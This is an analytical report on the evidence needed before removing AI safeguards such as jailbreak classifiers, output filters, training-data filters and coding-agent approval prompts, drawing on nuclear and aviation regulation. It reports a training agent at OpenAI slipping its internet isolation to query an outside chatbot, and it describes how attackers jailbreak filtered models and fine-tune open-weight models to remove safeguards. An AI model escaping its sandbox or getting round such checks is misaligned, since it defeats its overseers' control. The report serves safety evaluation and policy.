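In the team's tests, combining the two filters more than made up for these losses. On about 7,000 saved exchanges from earlier red-teaming, such a cascade let fewer attacks through than the external classifier did when it checked everything, and used about a hundredth of the computation. The probe's scores correlated less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe probably catches some attacks that the classifier would miss. But the saved attacks came from people who were not trying to beat this probe.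 A developer could find out what it misses in real use by sending a random sample of the unescalated exchanges to the external classifier.

### The evidence for the switch

Cunningham and colleagues paid outsiders to attack each version of the system, with rewards of up to $35,000. The attackers tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. The researchers counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

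| Version | Attackers' queries | High-risk attacks found | Per million queries | Computing cost, first version = 100 | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier on all traffic | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

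Anthropic says the exchange classifier cut successful attacks by more than half. This claim compares the first two rows and depends on only two attacks in the second. If the two versions were equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would still do this well about a quarter of the time. The three newer versions together provide better evidence. They had 8 high-risk attacks in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce so large an improvement less than 5% of the time. However, the team changed the guarded model, half the questions and the rewards between some of the campaigns, so the filters may not explain all of the difference.

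Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. They found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to find, and none that answered all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The previous version gives reason for caution, because its bounty campaign also ended without an attack that answered every question, yet experts working outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and considerable effort.

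The evidence on compute savings is much stronger. The 40-fold saving is relative to running the exchange classifier on everything. Compared with the team's version of the original pair, the saving is about 29-fold, which is still large. The reduction in refusals also depends on the comparison. The new system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long shadow deployment, in which a filter scores real traffic without acting on it. That is 87% below the 0.38% from 2025, but only about a third below the 0.073% the team measured for its own version of the old design.

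Anthropic had good reason to replace the old filters, because the new system costs far less and is probably harder to beat. But none of the campaigns included a model without a filter, so the results cannot show how much protection the new system adds. Cunningham and colleagues note that an exchange classifier could run alongside the old output classifier, but they did not test the two together, so it is unknown whether the old output classifier would still have caught anything.

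### Whether a well-trained model needs a filter

A stronger claim is that a model with good enough safety training needs no output filter. Safety training has improved since 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* proposes training models by judging their answers instead of the user's apparent intent, so the model learns to do some of what an output filter does. This made models safer on questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and left them about equally safe on openly malicious ones. Anthropic's latest models also resisted nearly all the prompt injections in the Trajectory Labs test without any other safeguard.

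Neither result supports removing a filter against weapons recipes, because the first compares two ways of training and the second concerns a different kind of attack. The most direct evidence is still the 2025 test, in which safety training alone stopped only 14% of jailbreaks. Newer models would probably do better, but a developer would have to repeat that test, with attackers who adapt, to find out by how much.

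Filtering the training data relies on a different argument, that a model can't output information it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two blocklist terms, about 8% of the main training data. The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects but much worse on the filtered one. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, or further training, on 300 million tokens of the missing material, whereas earlier methods usually failed within a few hundred steps.

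In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the computing power. For whole-document filtering, the fraction was about one 30th. Both methods worked better as models grew, which is encouraging for much larger ones. But Rathi and Radford warn that models which learn efficiently might pick up a subject from a few examples that the filter mislabels. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from stray phrases in English documents.

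O'Brien and colleagues found two limits of data filtering that matter more for removing an output filter. First, their filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A chatbot that can search the web could find such passages itself. Second, filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones.

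Their study also compared data filtering with circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. They tested models with neither method, with each alone, and with both. Circuit breaking stopped models from using a harmful passage in the prompt, and data filtering held up much better against fine-tuning. The combination resisted several attacks better than either method alone, so neither made the other unnecessary. They did not test whether an output filter would add protection.

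### What Moonshot's data filter achieved

Hacking is harder to filter than biology. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from its newest model's training. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks in an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The filter therefore removed only about a sixth of the model's improvement over Kimi K3.

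The released model failed on 19% of the tasks instead of 9.5%, but that would hardly stop an attacker who had several flaws to choose from. If each attempt succeeded independently, an attacker with two flaws would have a 96% chance of exploiting at least one, down from 99%.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives details that help explain the small effect. Moonshot removed the material from two later stages of training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start. Because the model was built on Kimi K3, it kept whatever K3 had already learned. Moonshot also kept general coding tasks, and understanding a program well helps with breaking it. Finally, each test task supplied the program's source code and a hint, so the model was given much of what it needed. Data filtering had also failed to protect against biological questions in that situation.

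Moonshot's result is thus weak evidence against filtering data from the beginning, but strong evidence that developers cannot assume a filter worked just because they removed the obvious documents. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing both scores, since the 81% alone would not have shown how little the filter did.

### Models that anyone can run

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download the numbers that define it and run it on their own machines without the developer's filters. Users of a closed model cannot avoid those filters because they reach the model through the developer's servers.

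| Safeguard | How someone running an open model can get rid of it |
|---|---|
| Input or output filter | By not running it |
| Refusal training | By fine-tuning the model, often for a few hundred steps or fewer |
| Training-data filter | By teaching the model the missing material, or supplying it in the prompt |

Releasing a model's weights lets any user run it without its output filter. The developer cannot reverse this because it cannot recall the copies. A safety case for an open model should therefore assume that there is no filter and rely on tests in which attackers may fine-tune the model and give it any documents they like.

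Some current open models have little protection to remove. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes that test AI models, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out cyberattacks. The model completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts.

Moonshot defends the release of K3.1 Pro by arguing that closed models available for at least three months are still better at hacking, and that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. The second argument has some force. The first relies on a doubtful comparison, because users of a closed model may not be able to get everything it can do. When the two institutes compared Kimi K3 with American closed models, they switched off those models' system-level safeguards, which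 stay on in the public versions. An attacker may therefore get more help from an open model that scores 81% than from a closed one that scores higher but blocks the request.

Open models also affect how useful a closed model's filter is. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open model is about as good at hacking as the best closed ones were half a year earlier. A filter on an old closed model may therefore be pointless, because an open model will do the same job. But the newest closed models can do things that no open model can yet, so their filters still give defenders several months to prepare. According to The Decoder, the British institute warns that the lag is no reason for complacency, because open models' growing abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

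Filtering training data remains the most promising protection for open models, but O'Brien and colleagues do not regard 10,000 steps of fine-tuning as a high barrier. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Collecting good training material may be harder, since the dataset and tests they borrowed had cost over $200,000 to make. None of their defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the relevant passage in the prompt. They note that such an attacker may gain little from the model, having already found the passage.

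## How nuclear power and aviation decide when a protection may go

The teams that dropped the KL penalty decided for themselves what evidence was enough, and so did Anthropic when it replaced the approval prompts. A nuclear plant operator or an airline usually has to persuade a regulator before removing a protection, and some regulators have published what evidence they expect.

### The nuclear standard

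The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, covers changes to the terms of a US plant's licence, such as testing certain valves less often. It has five principles:

1. The plant still meets the regulations, unless its operator openly asks for an exemption.
2. The change is consistent with defence in depth.
3. The plant keeps sufficient safety margins.
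4. Any increase in risk is small.
5. The operator monitors the effects of the change.

The operator has the burden of proof and must consider why the requirement existed. The NRC expects operators to use the same analysis to find protections that need strengthening as well as those they would like to drop.

The main number in the fourth principle is the frequency of core damage, an accident in which the reactor's fuel overheats badly. Analysts estimate it with a probabilistic risk assessment. They list the ways an accident could start and the failures that would have to follow for core damage to occur, then calculate how likely each combination is.

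| Added core damage, per reactor per year | What the NRC normally does |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers the change |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not consider it |

The limits for a large, early release of radioactivity are ten times stricter. If 100 reactors each added the full 1 in 100,000, together they would have one extra core damage accident every 1,000 years on average.

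Suppose a plant has two electric cooling pumps and a third that runs on steam. About once in 100 years, something happens that will damage the core unless at least one pump works. Each electric pump fails 1% of the time, and the steam pump fails 5% of the time, independently of the others. The operator wants to retire the steam pump, which would have saved the core in 95% of the cases where both electric pumps fail. The added frequency of core damage is therefore

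0.01 × (probability that both electric pumps fail) × 0.95

| If one electric pump fails, chance that the other does too | Probability that both fail | Added core damage, per million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.01% | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 9.5 |
| 20% | 0.2% | 19 |

The NRC would consider the change if the electric pumps fail independently. With correlated failure at 10%, it would consider the change only if the plant's total risk were low enough, and at 20% it normally wouldn't. Each pump is equally reliable in all three cases, so the difference comes from correlated failure. An operator who assumed 10% would have to explain why 20% is unreasonable, because the guide calls for testing other plausible assumptions and reviewers examine results near a limit more closely.

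### Why a low calculated risk is not enough

Even if the calculated increase were below 1 in a million, the operator would still have to satisfy the other principles. Without the steam pump, the plant would rely on two pumps that both need electricity. The NRC lists seven considerations for judging the effect on defence in depth, including whether backup equipment still works in different ways, whether a single cause could now disable several components, and whether the change creates new opportunities for human error.

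The NRC also considers whether the operator is relying too much on procedures in place of equipment. Training staff to connect a portable pump might bring the calculated risk back down, but the NRC prefers engineered systems. An AI developer makes a similar substitution if it switches off a filter and asks employees to read the logs more carefully.

These checks are necessary because a risk assessment includes only the failures its analysts thought of. Analysts can express doubt about a pump's failure rate as a range, and compare different models of how people behave in an emergency. But it is difficult or impossible to estimate the risk from whatever they left out. AECL's analysis of the Therac-25 left out programming errors, and better estimates of everything else would not have corrected the omission.

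The NRC chose a stricter policy than letting operators drop every measure not needed for adequate protection, because of such uncertainties and because new safety issues kept appearing even in a mature industry. It also tracks the cumulative effect of changes. An operator can propose several changes together, so that improvements offset losses, but should not make likely accidents more frequent in exchange for making unlikely ones rarer.

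### How twin-engine airliners won longer routes

Twin-engine airliners used to have to stay close to airports in case one engine failed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gradually relaxed this protection as engines became more reliable. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) traces the rule to 1936, when twin-engine aircraft needed landing fields at least every 100 miles. In 1953, the limit became 60 minutes' flying time from an adequate airport, at the speed the aircraft can fly on one engine.

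The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes how the limit then grew. The shutdown rates below come from that rule and from the certification standard, the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*. The last column is calculated from these rates, assuming that the two engines fail independently.

| Maximum time from an airport | Introduced | Highest allowed rate of engine shutdowns, per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance that the second engine also stops during the diversion |
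|---|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes, in the Caribbean | 1977 | None given | – |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 207 minutes, in the North Pacific | 2000 | 0.02 | 1 in 14,500 |
| 240 minutes or more, in certain regions | 2007 | 0.01 | 1 in 25,000 |

Apart from the small extension in 2000, each increase in distance required the engines to improve by a larger proportion, so the calculated danger on each diversion fell. Aircraft approved for 120 minutes at the higher rate also needed a list of corrections that would bring that rate down to 0.02.

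Under the original route to approval, an aircraft type with a particular engine needed about 250,000 engine-hours of service. The airline needed a year's experience with that combination before it could fly 120 minutes from an airport, and another year at 120 minutes before it could move to 180.

250,000 hours is a fairly small sample. Five shutdowns in that time give a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.006 to 0.047. The record was more informative than the count alone, because the FAA also assessed why each engine had stopped and what would prevent it from happening again.

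Small fleets have the same problem after approval. In an example from the FAA, an airline with 100 aircraft could have seven shutdowns in a year and stay below a rate of 0.01, while an airline with ten would exceed it after one. The FAA therefore does not revoke approval for a high rate alone. It looks for a common cause, and if it finds one in the airline's programme, it may shorten the permitted distance or revoke the approval until the airline corrects the problem.

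Besides reliable engines, the aircraft needed three independent electrical generators and a system that could suppress a cargo fire for the whole diversion plus 15 minutes. Airlines had to check the weather at diversion airports and carry enough fuel to reach them. Twin-engine airliners ran out of fuel in 1983 and 2001 and landed without engine power. More reliable engines would not have helped, and the 2007 rule added a requirement for a low-fuel warning.

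That rule also extended some protections to passenger aircraft with three or four engines. Their operators objected that 35 years of experience showed such rules were unnecessary. The FAA replied that aircraft were flying more remote routes and that some of the airports they might need had closed. These changes made the operators' good record weak evidence about safety on the new routes.

### Why Europe kept the second pilot

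Aircraft manufacturers asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. EASA commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots on duty. The researchers reviewed earlier work, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

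Their reasons concern what the second pilot does besides flying the aircraft.

| What the second pilot does | What happens when that pilot is asleep |
|---|---|
| Notices if the other pilot becomes ill or drowsy | Available sensors can't match a colleague, who took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle incapacitation in an earlier study |
| Checks the other pilot's decisions | In one simulation, a lone pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the mistake was corrected only when the colleague returned |
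| Helps in an emergency | The pilot may be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking |
| Takes over during toilet breaks | The lone pilot can't leave the seat for up to 150 minutes |

The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems that would replace the second pilot, so nobody could estimate how well those systems would work. The researchers withheld support for flying with one pilot because this evidence was missing, not because they had proved it more dangerous. That is the right result when the burden of proof is on those who want the change.

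In a simulator experiment, Rutten and colleagues found no effect of grogginess on how crews performed after an interrupted rest, but they did not conclude that there was none. They relied on earlier research showing that grogginess can last 35 minutes. Non-inferiority trials also avoid the common mistake of treating a failure to find a difference as proof that none exists.

European rules already let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, so the proposal would greatly extend an existing exception. EASA has not ruled it out, but wants manufacturers to develop the new cockpit technology and use it first on flights with two pilots. Those flights could show which problems only the technology catches and which only the second pilot catches, without making passengers depend on the technology.

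### Which parts carry over to AI

Many researchers want AI regulation to borrow from nuclear power and aviation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of their work, finds the literature on domestic safety rules quite optimistic. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that civilian nuclear power is a fairer comparison for AI than nuclear weapons. But three differences limit what an AI developer can copy from them.

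The most obvious problem is that AI models change too quickly to build up a comparable record. The FAA's example fleet of 100 aircraft would take 125 days to accumulate 250,000 engine-hours, and its airline would then need many more months of experience. An AI company might have replaced its model by then. A popular chatbot can collect millions of conversations in a day, but those conversations are evidence about that model and not necessarily about the next one.

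Aviation has a better precedent. For the Boeing 777, the FAA introduced a way to approve an aircraft with no service record. The manufacturer must show that it has removed the faults found in its earlier designs. It must also run the engine through a long test and then take it apart, fly the longest permitted diversions, and report and correct problems during development. An AI developer could similarly test each new model on every failure found in its predecessors before relying on an old approval.

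A more serious difference is that AI safeguards face attackers, who adapt to defences. The typical hazards in Regulatory Guide 1.174 are equipment failures, fires, floods, earthquakes and high winds, which don't adapt. Nor does an engine fail more often because somebody has published a way to make it fail. Auto mode had a perfect score in one test, but a researcher soon built a different attack that usually worked. A failure rate measured in ordinary use therefore can't set an upper limit on an attacker's success.

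Finally, the link between a failure and harm is less direct for AI. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts a chemical spill, which directly causes illness, with AI risks that may depend on a model's capabilities or knowledge. The NRC's limits on core damage derive from a goal of keeping the added risk to the public to 0.1% of the other risks people face. Nobody can make the same calculation for an AI's answer about poisons, because the answer may repeat a textbook or help somebody commit murder.

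| Rule | Principle worth keeping | Why the number does not transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Added core damage below 1 in 100,000 a year | Limit both the increase in risk and the total | AI harms vary too much in severity |
| At most 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 hours | Require better performance before allowing more risk | Attackers can change the failure rate overnight |
| 250,000 engine-hours of service | Gain experience and investigate every failure | The model may change before the record is long enough |
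| Backup equipment that works in different ways | Check for correlated failure separately from the total risk | There is no number |
| Safety equal to that of two pilots | Replace everything the old safeguard does | There is no number |

Researchers disagree about how much probabilities can help. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) argues that probabilistic methods have worked in fields with little historical data because they combine data with expert judgement. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) predicts that traditional safety cases will have difficulty providing the certainty that nuclear uses of AI require. Both could be right, because a rough estimate can show which safeguard deserves attention first without being precise enough to justify removing one, especially when the harm is too rare to measure in tests.

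*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) proposes borrowing methods that do not need failure probabilities. One is bounding analysis, which works out how bad the result could be under pessimistic assumptions. Before removing the poison filter, for instance, the team could assume the new training fails completely and ask what would still stop a dangerous answer. If nothing would, the team would be relying on the training alone, however low its measured miss rate.

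### Whether such standards would block useful changes

Standards like these can be slow. The general limit for twin-engine aircraft stayed at 60 minutes from 1953 until the 1980s. If AI developers had to collect two years of experience before each removal, they might never remove anything.

Delay can also make people less safe. In Anthropic's study, auto mode's classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did. A rule keeping the classifier out of Claude Code for two years would have left many users with the weaker safeguard. Similarly, the NRC's policy will sometimes make a plant keep a protection it doesn't need.

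The objection is strongest against rules that delay new safeguards, but the standards described here mainly restrict removing old ones. A developer could have introduced the classifier immediately and kept approval prompts for the riskiest actions while collecting evidence. Those prompts would still interrupt users, but much less than prompts for every command.

Aviation's record also shows that a strict standard can allow a lot of change. Long-distance flights by twin-engine aircraft under these rules grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the rate of engine shutdowns fell to less than half its 1980s level. The FAA gives its requirements much of the credit. The rules gave manufacturers a clear commercial reason to improve their engines, though engines might have improved anyway.

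Regulators have also added faster routes when the original ones became a burden. The FAA lets airlines substitute other evidence for some of the required experience, and as of 2008, most approvals since that change had used this option. Regulatory Guide 1.174 is partly meant to help operators drop unnecessary requirements. In June 2026, the NRC endorsed another method for evaluating plant changes. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* (2026) describes it as a way to save time and money.

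The amount of evidence required can also depend on what is at stake. The NRC asks for less analysis when a change clearly adds very little risk. An AI developer could likewise require only a short test before letting a coding agent edit files without approval, if users can easily undo the edits, but require much stronger evidence before switching off a filter that blocks weapons recipes.

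## Removing a safeguard in stages

The FAA allowed airlines to fly twin-engine aircraft on longer routes in stages, and reviewed how each stage had gone before allowing the next. AI developers can withdraw a safeguard in the same way, usually over weeks or months. This can expose problems that the tests missed, and it limits the damage if the safeguard is still needed.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it will miss |
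|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the old safeguard silently | Real cases that only the old safeguard would have stopped | What attackers will try once they know it has gone |
| 2. Remove it for a small, low-stakes group | How people behave without it | Rare harms, and harms that arise only in high-stakes work |
| 3. Restore it if results reach a limit set in advance | A rise in the harms the team counts | Harms that nobody thought to count |
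| 4. Widen the group step by step | Rarer harms, and problems of new kinds of user | Damage that takes longer to appear than a step lasts |
| 5. Repeat the tests for each new model | Failures that the new model brings | Whatever the tests have always missed |

### Silent running

A safeguard runs silently when it still checks every case and records the result but no longer blocks anything. The poison chatbot's filter would keep checking for chemical names, and the team would read every answer it would have blocked. Suppose the filter flags 400 answers in a month, and 394 of them went to students and pest controllers while 6 would have helped a poisoner. The filter's marginal contribution that month was the 6 harmful answers it would have blocked, and that number should be compared with the team's margin.

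A silent run already removes the safeguard, since those six people did get their answers. For severe harms, the team should first leave the filter on and send a copy of each blocked request to the model in a closed environment. The team can then see, without exposing anyone to harm, whether the newly trained model would have refused the request, though not what the user would have asked next.

Some safeguards cannot run in the background, recording what they would have done without intervening. Human approval requires someone to read the action, so the nearest equivalent is to show people a random sample of actions that the classifier allowed and ask which they would have refused. Training software can record the KL divergence without penalizing the model for it, but the record doesn't show how the model would have behaved with the penalty.

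Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a check that looked for conflicts between a representative sample of the company's training data and rewards and the published principles that guide its models. The check found nothing that existing reviews were not already catching, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. Anthropic later ran the check again on a sample of training data, and it flagged nothing.

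Anthropic was right to look at what the check added to the other reviews. But it did not publish the sample size or say whether it had tested the check on planted conflicts. If the sample held 300 independent items, up to 1% of the training data could still contain conflicts that only this check would catch.

### A small group and a way back

The first people to lose a safeguard should be those who can most easily recover from a mistake, such as programmers with backups working on hobby projects. Their results will be weak evidence about the risk to a hospital's database or about rare harms. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent sessions without a serious failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as one in 1,000, or about 1,000 failures in the next million sessions. Widening the trial to 30,000 sessions, still without a serious failure, would lower that bound tenfold if the new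 users resemble the old ones.

A small group of users can still find problems that tests miss. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff saw a model misbehave during monitored internal use in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and later restored part of it.

The team has to decide before the trial which results will bring the safeguard back. One confirmed case should be enough for the worst harms. For lesser ones, the team has to set a monthly limit. Suppose it can accept an average of two extra harmful actions a month in the trial group. If it restores the safeguard after any month with four or more, it will do so needlessly in about 14% of months when the average is two. If the average has tripled to six, it has a 15% chance of missing the increase in any one month. Raising the limit to six reduces needless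 restorations to 2% of months but raises the chance of missing a tripled rate to 45%. Restoring a safeguard for a few weeks usually does little harm, so the lower limit is normally better.

A limit is useful only if somebody acts quickly when it is crossed. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its isolation from the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, gives these times and adds that a central system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

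The old safeguard also has to stay in working order. A team that deletes its filter or reassigns its reviewers cannot restore them quickly. OpenAI took about a day to return to the previous GPT-4o, even though it had been running that model days earlier.

The case for removing a safeguard must be made again for each new model, which may fail in ways its predecessor did not. Automation is making the repeat tests faster. Anthropic built a system that looks for ways past its biological weapons filters, and compared it with people who had attacked those filters for rewards. Across eight questions and three generations of filter, the system beat the best human attack in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests took weeks or months. The result does not justify ending the contests, since people may still find attacks that the system misses.

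### How Anthropic introduced auto mode

Auto mode went through some of these stages. Anthropic released it in March 2026 as a research preview on the Team plan and planned to extend it to Enterprise and API customers within days. Developers had to turn it on, and administrators could forbid it. Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments, where a mistake would do less damage.

By August, auto mode was also the default for Anthropic's own staff, whose agents could do serious harm. In one session, the classifier stopped an agent that was about to shut down training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Anthropic described three such successes inside the company but no misses, so these cases show that the classifier can prevent serious damage, but not how often it fails to do so.

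On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except for people who had already set a different default. It stayed optional at first for Enterprise and API customers, to give their administrators time to review the change. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week on the same three plans, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default.

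It is sensible to start with volunteers, then move to individuals and small teams, and only then to large organizations. But volunteers may be more skilled than the people who receive auto mode by default, so the preview could not show how those people would fare. Anthropic also did not say in its announcement what results would lead it to reverse the change.

The October step went beyond the published evidence. Anthropic said it had used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but it published data only for Claude Code. Programmers can usually undo a bad edit with version control, but people using other apps may not be able to undo a mistake.

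Organizations can run their own staged removal. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) advises them to decide which permission mode each group of staff starts in and who may change it. A company could therefore give auto mode to the team building prototypes months before giving it to the team that runs its payment system.

### What Anthropic kept

Anthropic removed routine approval but kept several protections around it.

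| Protection | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to outsiders | It may not recognize what the agent is sending, or where |
| Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session | It does not return if the classifier misses the dangerous actions |
| Users' own rules against particular actions apply before the classifier | They cover only what somebody thought of |
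| Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes by hand | People may not follow the advice |
| Users and administrators can go back to approval prompts | They may not know that they have a reason to |

The first two depend on the classifier's judgement, so they will tend to fail when the classifier does. If an agent does one disastrous thing and the classifier mistakes it for routine work, neither will trigger. The users' own rules are more independent of the classifier because they match fixed patterns, and an organization can add rules for the actions it fears most.

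Auto mode is stricter in one respect than the system it replaced. Nearly half of active command-line users had written broad rules to avoid prompts. Auto mode sets those rules aside because they would also let commands skip the classifier, so the change added a check for these users.

### What the production sessions show

Anthropic's evidence from real use comes from May and June 2026, before auto mode became the default. Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model rated each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained harm at that level or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared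 with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Those percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. In the invented figures below, the two modes are equally dangerous.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious harm, all flagged | 63 | 63 |
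| All flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Serious harm as a share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Something like this could happen if a block by the classifier makes a session more likely to be flagged. Blocks are common enough to matter, since about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included one. The bias could also run the other way, which would make auto mode safer than it looks. Anthropic did not publish the number of flagged sessions or the total, so outsiders cannot tell which way any bias runs or calculate a confidence interval.

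Differences between users could produce the same gap. Users chose whether to turn on auto mode in those months, and someone changing a live database had good reason to keep the prompts. Suppose that, in either mode, serious harm occurs in 12% of flagged sessions that touch live systems and 1% of those that don't. If 48% of the flagged manual sessions and 13% of the flagged auto mode sessions touched live systems, the overall rates would again be 6.3% and 2.4%.

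The grader could wrongly count a drastic action as unrequested harm when the user read the prompt and knowingly approved the action but never explicitly asked for it. The grader may also fail to recognize some of the same kinds of damage as the classifier, in which case the classifier will allow that damage and the grader will not count it.

The study of paid testers avoided most of these problems by showing people and the classifier the same commands, and the classifier did far better. The production data also suggest that auto mode is safer in real work, but they are too open to bias to establish this on their own or to show how much safer it is.

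Anthropic could have settled the question with a staged rollout, choosing at random which accounts received the new default first and then comparing a random sample of all sessions in each group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from six serious harms per 10,000 sessions to three, it would have needed about 80,000 sessions in each group, and more if many came from the same users.

### Weighing the two mistakes

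Keeping an unnecessary safeguard costs time and money. Removing a necessary one causes harm, some of which people can undo. A simple formula gives the expected loss from a removal:

expected loss = p × n × H × (1 − r)

Here p is the probability that the safeguard is still needed, n is the number of extra incidents before the team restores the safeguard, H is the damage from one incident, and r is the reversible share of that damage. Removing the safeguard makes sense if this loss is smaller than the cost of keeping it. The figures below are invented and cover one year.

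| Safeguard | p | n | H | r | Expected loss from removal | Cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of edits to project files | 50% | 1,000 | $200 | 95% | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Approval of changes to a live service | 20% | 10 | $500,000 | 20% | $800,000 | $100,000 |
| Filter against weapons recipes | 1% | 1 | $10 billion | 0% | $100 million | $5 million |

The safeguard most likely to be needed is the one to remove, because users can easily undo nearly all the damage. The weapons filter is the least likely to be needed, but the probability of needing it would have to fall below 0.05% before removing it did more good than harm. No test can justify that much confidence, because the chance that the test itself is misleading is higher than that. It is also questionable to weigh mass death against other benefits, and some people would refuse the trade however large the benefits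 were.

Starting with a small group reduces n, but also how much the company learns. If the company first dropped approval of live changes for 5% of users, the expected loss would fall from $800,000 to $40,000. But even if the safeguard were needed, the company would expect only half an incident in the trial, so it would have a 61% chance of seeing none. A clean trial would lower p only from 20% to about 13%, and the expected loss from full removal would still be about $527,000. The company would learn more by having people review a sample of the allowed changes, because they could also spot dangerous changes that did no damage.

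The downsides of keeping a safeguard include any harm it causes, for instance when irritated users turn off every protection, and any work it prevents. Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, users submitted about 25% more code changes. Self-selection may inflate that figure, since people with a lot of routine code to write have the most reason to adopt auto mode.

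### Who decides under company rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, so it has little bearing on approval prompts in a coding tool. It does cover the filters against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic promises to "maintain equally or more robust measures over time", including classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers.

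This comes close to a standard for removal. Because the baseline for comparison is fixed, a series of small losses should not add up unnoticed. But it doesn't specify how large a loss is acceptable or which test to use. A new filter could also be as robust overall as the old one and still miss attacks that the old one would have caught.

Other safeguards have weaker protection. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that describes its safeguards against catastrophic risks. It must keep to that description or report noteworthy changes, generally in a later report, so the public may learn of a removal months afterwards. Anthropic also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk, but it does not define "significantly".

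Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and how to act on it, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if the decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an external review, according to Anthropic's history of the policy (2026). About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

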